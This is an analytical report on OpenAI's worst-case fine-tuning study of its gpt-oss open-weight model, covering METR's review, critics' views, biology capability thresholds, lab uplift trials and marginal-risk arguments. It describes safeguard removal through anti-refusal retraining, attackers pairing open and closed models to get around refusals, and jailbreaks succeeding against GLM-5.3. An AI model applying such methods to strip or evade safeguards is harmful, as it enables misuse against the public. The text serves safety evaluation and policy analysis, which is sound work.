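The sixth urgent item was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. METR counted it as partially addressed because OpenAI still kept its thresholds private.

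### Why the counts differ

According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, one more than the eight in METR's table. The difference is almost certainly the request for clear criteria. OpenAI listed "Preparedness criteria" as implemented, but METR gave that item only partial credit.

The card gives no separate total for METR. It reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. That nine is a different count from the nine in METR's account, so quoting "9 of 12" as METR's verdict makes the verdict sound more favourable than it was.

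The two sets of figures also do not quite match. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the total leaves five for SecureBio and Daniel Kang, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the urgent total leaves six. Perhaps some recommendations overlapped, and OpenAI counted one as urgent if any reviewer had marked it so.

OpenAI did at least explain why it turned down three urgent recommendations. These presumably came from the other reviewers, since METR considered all six of its own at least partly addressed.

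One was to apply best-of-N scaffolding to every evaluation, so that the model makes several attempts and a selection step keeps the best. OpenAI had tried a version of this in the cybersecurity tests and expected little benefit from extending it to the other evaluations.

Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI replied that the test, despite its limits, measured something the others did not. METR had wanted OpenAI to strengthen the same test and justify its use, so OpenAI could not have followed both recommendations. Because some recommendations conflicted, the share OpenAI adopted is only a rough measure of how well it listened.

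The third, and most interesting, was a reviewer's suggestion to estimate what an attacker could achieve by combining open and closed models. The attacker could put most of their questions to a stronger closed model and use the open one only where the closed one refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models hardly ever refused the harmless questions in its tests, except in *Gryphon Free Response*, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair point about the tests OpenAI had, but it leaves the reviewer's question unanswered, and OpenAI might have got at least a partial answer from *Gryphon Free Response*.

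### The limits on METR's independence

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It disclosed this at the top of the account and said the approval process had not changed its conclusions. METR made one material edit, removing a passage about differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI had requested the removal because it treats drafts as confidential.

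The missing passage came from the discussion of OpenAI's response to the request for clear High criteria, the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully addressed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the draft was more specific about the thresholds or only worded differently.

Such terms were normal for OpenAI's outside testers. The sample contract clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 let testers use their work for non-commercial research, provided they reveal nothing confidential and get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the agreement itself. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

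These terms give OpenAI a good deal of power over what the public learns, but it does not seem to have used that power to silence criticism. METR still published that OpenAI had not made its thresholds available for outside scrutiny, and it reported the removal of the passage. Readers can therefore put some trust in the criticisms METR made, but they can conclude less from what it did not criticize, because its scope was narrow and some of what it knew was confidential.

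Because OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, anyone can test them, retrain them and publish the results without asking the company. But the study's retrained versions remain private, so an outside group would have to repeat that work from the beginning.

### What each commentator praised

Steven Adler gave the most specific praise. In posts that Mowshowitz quoted, he credited OpenAI with doing some fine-tuning, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it adopted and which it did not. He added that he didn't always follow the company's reasoning but thought it "great they share info". Adler was praising OpenAI for doing the work and showing enough of it for others to disagree, without saying that the tests gave the right answer.

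David Manheim's "very low bar" was the record of other AI developers. Mowshowitz wrote that when Meta or DeepSeek published a model, they showed no visible sign of having asked what malicious fine-tuning could do with it. OpenAI could easily do better than that, and doing so does not show that its precautions were adequate. Manheim also approved partly because he believed gpt-oss would be little more useful to a bioterrorist than models already available without monitoring, which is an argument about the state of the market more than about OpenAI's conduct.

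Mowshowitz would not go as far as Manheim's "as responsibly as possible", preferring "as responsibly as one could in practice expect". He was much firmer that fine-tuning is a mandatory part of safety testing for open models, asking, "If you don't do it, did you even safety test?" He also wanted developers to test closed models this way.

He also approved of OpenAI's rule for deciding, which was to consider whether the retrained model reached High and whether it went substantially beyond existing open models. But his approval was conditional on OpenAI really being prepared to withhold the model if the answers had been different. Outsiders can't verify that from a single case in which both answers favoured release. The postponement in July 2025 shows that OpenAI was willing to delay for safety tests, which is some evidence of good faith, though cancelling the release would have been a far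 greater sacrifice.

Ryan Greenblatt looked more closely at the biology results in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He wrote that OpenAI's selection of experts seemed reasonable and "doesn't feel cherry-picked to me". He was fairly happy with the evaluations and how OpenAI presented them in its graphs. He also thought the company had done a reasonable job of elicitation, or drawing biological skills out of the model, for what he considered a low or moderate effort, since it had not carried out a research programme on how to do this.

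Greenblatt guessed that the experts were mostly satisfied with the quality of the evaluations after OpenAI made its changes, but said it was unclear what they thought the results meant overall. He wanted OpenAI to ask for such opinions in future, especially as models improve and the evidence becomes harder to interpret. METR likewise described its scope as answering OpenAI's question about how to improve the experiments. Citing the review as support for the decision to release gpt-oss therefore claims more than METR did.

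These were quick reactions to long technical documents, and they got some details wrong. Mowshowitz, for instance, wrote that OpenAI had cited Qwen and Kimi as comparable models in cybersecurity too, but OpenAI had compared gpt-oss there only with its own models. Such errors matter little to the view that OpenAI was right to fine-tune and to disclose, because anyone could confirm from the paper and the model card that it had done both.

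### The commitment OpenAI dropped

Alongside his praise, Adler complained in August 2025 that OpenAI had not kept an earlier commitment to test all its frontier models this rigorously. He said the company had "quietly removed" the commitment a few weeks after he drew attention to the problem.

His earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, supports most of this. In it, Adler argued that companies underestimate danger when they test only a general-purpose model and not versions trained to show how capable someone could make it at a dangerous task, such as designing a bioweapon. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing such task-specific versions, and he called its vision laudable. After going through OpenAI's public reports, he wrote that it was "not clear" that the company was following through, which was more careful than what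 he would say in August. The post is good evidence that the commitment existed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke it, since OpenAI could have run tests it did not report.

A commenter under the post recalled raising this idea in 2022, when their team was starting work on dangerous-capability tests. The commenter had warned colleagues that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of it, and the colleagues had agreed that they would get there eventually. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because people later build better tools around it. Someone replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those.

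OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced the change, emphasised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. Adler pointed out that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also told his followers that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that OpenAI had not strictly had to update it.

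OpenAI kept the requirement for open-weight models but dropped it for closed ones, so with gpt-oss the company did what its current rules required. The study is no less useful for that, but it wasn't a sign that OpenAI was raising its standards across the board.

There is a reasonable case for treating open and closed models differently, because a company can watch how people use a closed model and withdraw it, so the worst version an attacker could train matters less. But many companies sell fine-tuning on models they host, and outsiders have used these services to undo safeguards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A thief who stole a closed model's weights could also retrain it in private. These routes are less likely than downloading a public file, and how much testing they justify depends largely on how dangerous the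 model is. OpenAI's strongest closed models were more capable than gpt-oss, which is an argument for the broader commitment that Adler wanted back.

### Whether other developers followed

OpenAI released its next open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which classify content, on 29 October 2025. It relied on the gpt-oss study instead of conducting a new one, but ran ordinary safety tests of how the models behave in conversation, in case people ignored its advice not to use them as chatbots.

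This was a sensible shortcut. An attacker who wanted a starting point for malicious training already had gpt-oss itself, and practice in applying a content policy is unlikely to make a model much better at biology. It is less comfortable as a precedent, because a company that relied on an old study after a larger change would be taking a bigger risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data or subsequent training, rather than rely on old assessments by default.

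*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI was the only one of ten organisations to report tampering evaluations, which test a model after someone has modified it by fine-tuning or other means. The paper examined the documentation of one widely downloaded language model family from each organisation, all released between January and October 2025. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, LG's EXAONE-Deep, GSAI-ML's Llada-8B and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned no such evaluations. Neither did those for a group of image and video generators that people had used to make deepfakes.

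Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. They cautioned that developers may run such tests without reporting them. Their comparison stops in October 2025, and most of the models in it came out before gpt-oss, so it mainly shows how unusual OpenAI's study was and cannot show whether the study changed anyone's behaviour.

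OpenAI was ahead only in that respect. Like some others, it gave a paragraph to filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It reported nothing on training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its copies.

The Chinese company Z.ai later took more care with a release, in a different way. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security vulnerabilities. At first it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights two weeks later. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that Z.ai had added two weeks of safety evaluation first because of the model's advanced cybersecurity skills.

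This was a clear change from GLM-4.5, whose documentation mentioned none of the safeguards Casper and colleagues looked for. But IT之家 did not describe what the evaluation contained, and testing a model as published is very different from testing what an attacker could turn it into. Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.ai employees, present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, not of worst-case fine-tuning.

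Outsiders examined GLM-5.3 once its weights were public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. A US government centre had published an assessment of the model's cybersecurity capabilities twelve days earlier. Such testing can warn defenders but comes too late to affect the release decision. Anthropic also tested only how easily people could get around the safeguards, not how much more capable further training could make the model.

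Published guidance has meanwhile begun to recommend that developers test fine-tuned versions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case risk assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called such tests "a necessary step for open-weight release". Mowshowitz had made a similar point fifteen months earlier, but this time staff of a leading open-weight developer had helped to write it. Their framework's recommendations are not binding, but outsiders can now judge Z.ai's next release against them.

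Tse and colleagues also say that audits of open-weight systems need full access to a model's weights and internal states, whereas METR had a draft, a description of the data and some transcripts from a different model.

Requiring developers to test their models is of limited use while nobody agrees on how to do it. The Singapore document says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure, and noted that results can depend heavily on the training settings and the data. Attackers can also do things that OpenAI's study did not cover, such as merging the model with another or removing parts of it. Casper and colleagues warned that without common tests, developers may miss dangerous abilities or adopt superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they have chosen. They also thought that private companies had little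 incentive to develop robust safeguards for open models. A developer can publish straight away if it skips retraining its own model to be dangerous, which costs money and may reveal a reason not to release it.

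## Whether the tests showed that the model was below the danger threshold

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even a skilled attacker could not train it to reach High capability. Wallace and colleagues left that conclusion to the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group reviewed their results and decided that the retrained model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even with what OpenAI called its "field-leading training stack".

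To get from the test scores to that conclusion, one has to accept four premises:

1. The retrained gpt-oss is less capable than o3.
2. o3 is below High.
3. The tests capture what matters for helping someone do severe harm.
4. The retraining brought out nearly everything the model can do.

Almost all the dispute was about biology. The argument is easier to accept in cybersecurity, where OpenAI judged that its most capable released models, o3 and ChatGPT Agent, were still well below the High threshold. A retrained gpt-oss that had matched o3 would therefore also have been well below it.

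### How far o3 was below High

The retrained gpt-oss did clearly worse than o3 on the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting and about as well on most of the others. If the two models are that close, the reassurance depends mostly on o3 being safely below the threshold, and there was little evidence that it was.

When OpenAI launched o3, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had determined that the model did not reach High in any area. By June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). On 17 July, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, the company launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution, because it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully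 help a novice cause severe biological harm. It classed the reasoning version of GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss, the same way.

METR counted o3 as ahead of the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. It added that o3 also fell short on the newer TroubleshootingBench. The count of three depends on the choice of baseline. On the Tacit Knowledge test, o3 beat the 63% score that marks the top fifth of individual experts, but not the 80% that the experts reached by consensus.

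Like o3, the retrained gpt-oss was ahead of the experts on three tests and behind them on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. But on ProtocolQA it fell almost 14 points short of the median expert, while o3 came within three points.

This suggests a better argument for OpenAI's conclusion than the comparison with o3, namely that gpt-oss was poor at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gives this reason too, writing in the model card that the model did not meet its "high indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging tasks". Someone who doubts that o3 was below High can still accept this argument, but only if they believe that a model that is bad at troubleshooting cannot help a novice much in other ways.

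Ryan Greenblatt did not think the tests ruled out High capability in biology. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. If gpt-oss could be High only if the stronger o3 was too, then the chance that gpt-oss is High, given that o3 is, would be 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%. On these numbers, the fact that gpt-oss scored lower than o3 should reassure people only a little.

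Greenblatt did not predict that either model was dangerous enough to qualify. He called it "plausible but unlikely" for gpt-oss, and had said before the release that he was not an expert in some of the relevant fields and knew much of the subject second-hand. But he complained that no test the public could inspect ruled it out. He was thinking of results like one that METR (2026) later cited, in which o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

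The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High without proof that it was. Under that standard, a 25% chance might have been enough to put gpt-oss in the same class. OpenAI could reply that Agent was more capable, and that a company cannot extend the same precaution to every model somewhere below the line. That is reasonable, but it leaves out that the precaution was much less restrictive for Agent. Treating a hosted product as High meant adding safeguards, whereas treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from a High rating for gpt-oss, where a mistake would be permanent, though this does not show that it bent the classification.

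### The unpublished criteria

Outsiders did not know what would have counted as High, which made the classification harder to check. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and for the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models, available safeguards "and more". When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

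The two answers are compatible, because the Safety Advisory Group weighs test results alongside other evidence. But registering a threshold in advance is meant to stop a developer from reinterpreting a bad result after seeing it, and outsiders can't confirm that it did if the threshold stays private. METR would prefer companies to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepted that this is difficult when a company adds new tests, and suggested that the company could instead show its current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

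The mention of safeguards in OpenAI's first answer is also puzzling, because High is a level of capability and does not depend on the protections around a model. OpenAI may have been describing its overall decision about risk, which does take safeguards into account, though they matter little for an open-weight model.

OpenAI's model card gives the 80th-percentile expert score as the indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, and it includes expert or human scores for other biology tests, so readers can see where gpt-oss fell short. But it doesn't specify how many tests a model would have to pass to be rated High, or whether failing ProtocolQA would be enough to keep it out of that category.

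Greenblatt believed that companies keep the details of their biology tests private for fear of spreading hazardous information. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, but it is hard to see how knowing the pass mark would help an attacker. Before gpt-oss came out, Greenblatt had urged companies to state their uncertainty in numbers and to let outside experts with no conflict of interest examine the tests and publish their own conclusions. One commenter replied that publicly admitting such capabilities could encourage people to try them. Another could not imagine a company's lawyers approving such a statement.

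Even with a published pass mark, the tests would not match the definition of High capability. In biology, that definition concerns help to novices, but the baselines mostly come from people with doctorates. A beginner might gain a lot from a model that does worse than experts, since it can still know far more than the beginner does. A model can also beat experts on the tests and be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask.

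### Whether someone else could have got more out of the model

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their retraining was limited by small datasets, simple tools and no further pre-training. The simple tools may be the most important of these limits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that software which lets a model plan, call outside tools and act on the results can make it more capable, and can also elicit help that the model alone would refuse to give.

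On the other hand, OpenAI gained very little where gpt-oss was weakest, even though it had training methods and in-house biology data that few attackers could match. It gained 1.7 points on ProtocolQA, and an attacker would have to add about eight times that to bring the retrained model up to the median expert. On TroubleshootingBench, reaching the expert threshold would take about four times the improvement OpenAI achieved.

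Those ratios are the best evidence that OpenAI had not stopped just short of the High threshold. They don't prove it, because OpenAI's method may have achieved little only because it was the wrong one. Wallace and colleagues thought that restoring the filtered biology texts might achieve more.

OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues trained o4-mini to stop refusing, as they had with gpt-oss, and compared the two. The models did about equally well on both biology and general tests. The team inferred that attackers might not get quick gains from putting biology data back.

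That reading is fair for ordinary biology texts but less convincing for the most hazardous documents, which OpenAI removed with a filter it had already used for GPT-4o. If OpenAI also filtered o4-mini's training data this way, neither model had seen those documents, so comparing the two can't show what the documents would add.

A user who had experimented with both versions of gpt-oss found that they produced gibberish when a prompt differed slightly from the expected format, and predicted that this brittleness would make them hard to fine-tune in practice. OpenAI's experience fits that prediction for specialist skills, but not for anti-refusal training, which worked almost perfectly.

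Independent evidence on worst-case training comes mostly from other models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, removed the safeguards from models in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families and measured how much this increased the dangerous knowledge and skill available in biochemistry and cybersecurity. The increase was substantial, and larger for bigger models. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, which is also the easiest step for an attacker. The study does not show how much dangerous capability a determined specialist could add to gpt-oss after that step.

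OpenAI's estimate therefore probably overstated what most people who might have misused the model in August 2025 could have done with it. The estimate is less reliable for later years, as people build better tools and collect better data, because they can apply both to weights they downloaded long ago.

### Whether the scores flattered a weak model

Some critics thought that OpenAI had overestimated gpt-oss. A commenter replying to Greenblatt called the model "very, very benchmaxxed", meaning tuned to do well on standard tests at the expense of everything else, and said that outsiders using private or unusual tests had ranked even the larger version below o4-mini and the largest Qwen models. Greenblatt found this plausible. He wrote that he had looked only at test scores and that the model could be much less capable than it appeared, but that other leading open models were probably tuned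 to the tests as well.

If this criticism is right, it weakens OpenAI's evidence but makes it more likely that the model is below the High threshold, because a model that does worse in use than in tests is less capable than its scores suggest.

The biology results do not fit the criticism very well. Tuning a model to well-known tests should help it most on published material, but gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the Chinese models on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures. OpenAI and its partners had never published the Tacit Knowledge questions either, and the retrained gpt-oss scored about as high as o3 on them.

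The complaints about reliability are more convincing. A benchmark gives a model credit for each correct answer, but someone following a procedure can lose several days of work to one confident mistake by the model. Novices would often miss the frequent factual errors that gpt-oss made, many of which an expert would catch.

### What written tests leave out

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post, who had worked in a laboratory, objected to the whole approach. The commenter wrote that making a biological weapon requires work with real cells and viruses, and that much of the necessary skill is hard to write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample or how hard to press when crushing cells. Written tests cover only some of what a person needs, and the commenter concluded that nobody really knew how much risk these models posed.

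The gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work means that test scores can overstate or understate the danger. People often argue that high scores overstate it because, if hands-on skill is what stops most novices, a model that can discuss experiments fluently does not remove the obstacle. Scores can also understate the danger. OpenAI's tests consist of separate questions, with each answer graded, while a real user could consult a model for weeks, describing each result and asking what to try next. A model that often fails to diagnose a written case might still help someone choose a workable method, find the right materials and avoid giving up. None of the four internal tests measured this kind of help.

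*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate. For four of the sets, Zhang also had results from experts with internet access, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three.

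On written tasks, models can help novices outscore specialists. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of the models even on tasks that required no equipment.

### Trials in real laboratories

The commenter with laboratory experience had been hoping for results from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where, as far as the commenter knew, OpenAI was helping to test novices on laboratory work. Results from a Los Alamos pilot came out in December 2025 in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to put a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model older than o3, and five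 could use only the internet.

Three of the five participants with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the study mainly as a lesson in how to run such trials, and some of their observations are more informative than the scores. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Users of o1 did not have that problem, but some said its long answers slowed them down.

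*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent protein.

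The AI group could use any of the leading models from three companies:

- OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series, and GPT-5 from 7 August
- Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.1 from 18 August
- Google's Gemini 2.5 series

The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial. Nobody used gpt-oss, but the trial included o3, so it is a fairly direct check on the claim that o3 was below High. The comparison group had internet access but no AI, which is close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition of High.

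In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and generally got further through the other procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated this range only after the planned analysis had found no clear effect, so it deserves some caution.

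The logs help explain why strong test scores did not carry over. Participants could get clear step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling genes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This is the best evidence yet for OpenAI's judgement about o3, and so indirectly for its judgement about gpt-oss. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. METR, which published reflections by one of the trial's authors, reported that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat when they saw the results. Someone who started from Greenblatt's 35% for o3 would have good reason to lower that estimate too.

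How far to lower it is less clear. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, and cited OpenAI's gpt-oss study as an example of such an estimate. Their participants had four hours of instruction in using AI, and used ordinary models that had no special biology training or added laboratory tools. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image and may have missed some useful help as a result, although gpt-oss cannot read images.

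The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. METR's author noted that it covered a single scenario, in which a novice tries to do laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. This gap matters less for assessing the High threshold, which is defined in terms of novices, than for assessing the overall danger.

Models have improved since the Active Site trial. In 2026, SecureBio found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol highly capable on all of its biology and biosecurity tests. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to current models, but its age matters much less for gpt-oss, which dates from the same summer as the trial.

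Trials like this are also too slow to inform most releases. METR reported that it cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The author proposed running one roughly every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict real help. If a trial showed the need, companies could then tighten the safeguards on a model they had already released. The author acknowledged that this plan fails for irreversible releases. The Active Site participants were in their sixth week when OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, and the results came out the following February.

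## Whether it is enough to be no worse than existing open models

A model might be safe to publish even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous it is, as long as people can already download one that is just as dangerous. OpenAI used this argument alongside its claim that gpt-oss was below High, concluding that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

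This second test compares gpt-oss with other open models, so it covers only marginal risk. Mowshowitz and Greenblatt both accepted that the comparison was relevant, but they worried about absolute risk, the total danger from models of a given capability being freely available. That risk can keep growing even if every new model passes the test.

### What a comparison with other models can show

A developer who wants to know how much harm its release will cause has to compare two futures, one in which it publishes the model and one in which it doesn't:

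marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

If an attacker always picks the best open model for the job, releasing a model that is worse than an existing one at every relevant task adds no risk, even if both models are very dangerous. It would be odd to blame the second developer for harm that the first had already made possible. In this sense, marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one developer's decision causes.

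Comparing gpt-oss with existing open models can't show whether the total danger is acceptable, because a new model can add nothing to the danger however high it already is. David Manheim expected gpt-oss to add little, but he also wrote that unmonitored models from other providers "can already enable bioterrorism", in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted. If he was right about both, OpenAI had added little to a situation that was already unacceptable.

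Ryan Greenblatt thought OpenAI's tests indicated fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological weapons. But he considered the overall risk from models this capable more relevant for avoiding a race to the bottom, in which developers keep lowering their precautions to match their competitors. Requiring each developer only to be no worse than the most dangerous open model lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

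Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the comparison with existing open models because a developer can do little about an open model once it is released. But that also means a mistake about the model's absolute level of danger is permanent, which is a reason to be stricter about that level.

### Mowshowitz on the two limits

OpenAI tested whether the models reached its High threshold, an absolute limit, and whether they substantially advanced on existing open models, a relative one. Mowshowitz thought this was the right rule if a company must release weights at all, provided that failing either test would have stopped the release. He reasoned that once someone else has created a certain level of danger, matching it doesn't make the situation that much worse.

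A developer bound only by a relative limit could match any rival, however reckless. Adding an absolute limit would cap that risk, but the relative limit would still be useful because, without it, a company could take open models from far below the danger threshold to just under it in a single release, leaving no room for error in the tests.

Neither limit was firm. OpenAI kept its criteria for High private, as METR had pointed out, and did not quantify a "significant" advance. A clause also lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model. If OpenAI used that clause, only the comparison with other models would remain.

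Mowshowitz was also less sure than OpenAI that gpt-oss had passed the relative test. One of the company's charts looked to him like "a potentially substantial jump", though he found the jump less prominent on other tests. His description best fits TroubleshootingBench, the test on unpublished laboratory procedures. He didn't know how much the gain mattered overall. He concluded that OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because it was better than what was already available, but not by too much, and he wrote that this process "can then repeat".

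### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues had given the same warning. An invented example shows how small steps could take open models past a danger threshold. Suppose the best open model scores 0 on a scale of dangerous capability, the threshold is 12, and developers agree not to release any model more than 3 points above the best open one. Four releases could then bring open models to the threshold, and a fifth could pass it, without anyone breaking the agreement.

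| Release (hypothetical) | Best open model beforehand | Highest score the rule allows | Points left to the danger line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

Four permissible releases together reach the line, with no developer contributing more than a quarter of the distance, because each new model becomes the baseline for the next. If developers instead had to stay within 3 points of the original model, no number of releases could go more than 3 points above it. OpenAI's definition of High has a fixed baseline of this kind, since it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

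An absolute limit of 12 would stop the fourth release only if the developer can tell that its model has reached 12. If its tests underestimate the model by 2 points, the model appears to score 10 and passes.

Random error makes small steps hard to detect. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so a difference of 3 points is only one or two questions. At each step, a developer could honestly report that its model was not statistically distinguishable from the best existing one, even though the four steps together would add up to a real increase.

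### How large a step gpt-oss was

The next table uses scores from the study by Wallace and colleagues to compare gpt-oss with the best score among DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on each of the four internal biology tests. A plus sign means gpt-oss was ahead.

| Test | Best rival | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Kimi K2, 74.6 | −6.6 | +1.1 |
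| Gryphon Free Response | Qwen3 Thinking, 76.8 | refused to answer | −5.3 |
| ProtocolQA | DeepSeek R1-0528, 23.8 | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | DeepSeek R1-0528, 18.4 | +4.6 | +7.3 |

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the retrained model was generally the most capable open model they tested, but that its lead was small or within the margin of error on most of the tests. Averaged over all four, it was 1.9 points ahead of the best rival scores. Under the hypothetical 3-point rule, it would pass if judged on that average but fail if judged on TroubleshootingBench alone. Whether it passes depends on how "substantially" is interpreted in practice, which Mowshowitz had worried about.

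OpenAI based its answer on what happened in "most" of the tests, so in effect it counted them. Counting keeps a single noisy result from deciding the answer. But it fits badly with OpenAI's reasoning about the High threshold, where the company put a lot of weight on how poorly the model worked out why an experiment had failed. If weak troubleshooting is what keeps a model below High, a lead in troubleshooting should count for more than one test in four.

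On TroubleshootingBench, the best earlier open model scored 18 points below OpenAI's indicative threshold. The retrained gpt-oss closed about 40% of that gap, and two more improvements of the same size would pass the threshold. The 40% figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the comparison did not treat the models equally.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The retrained gpt-oss had a browser and biology training that the Chinese models lacked. Compared with the gpt-oss version that had only stopped refusing, the retrained model scored 8.7 points higher on Tacit Knowledge, 9.0 on Gryphon Free Response, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. If the best rival on each test had gained as much, it would have beaten the retrained gpt-oss on the first three but still trailed by 5.3 points on TroubleshootingBench. This is only a guess, since other models might respond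 differently to the same training, but it suggests that unequal treatment explains gpt-oss's lead on ProtocolQA better than its lead on TroubleshootingBench.

OpenAI also added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 to the comparison during the study, too late for SecureBio's tests to include them. OpenAI wrote in the model card that these two models were so capable that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

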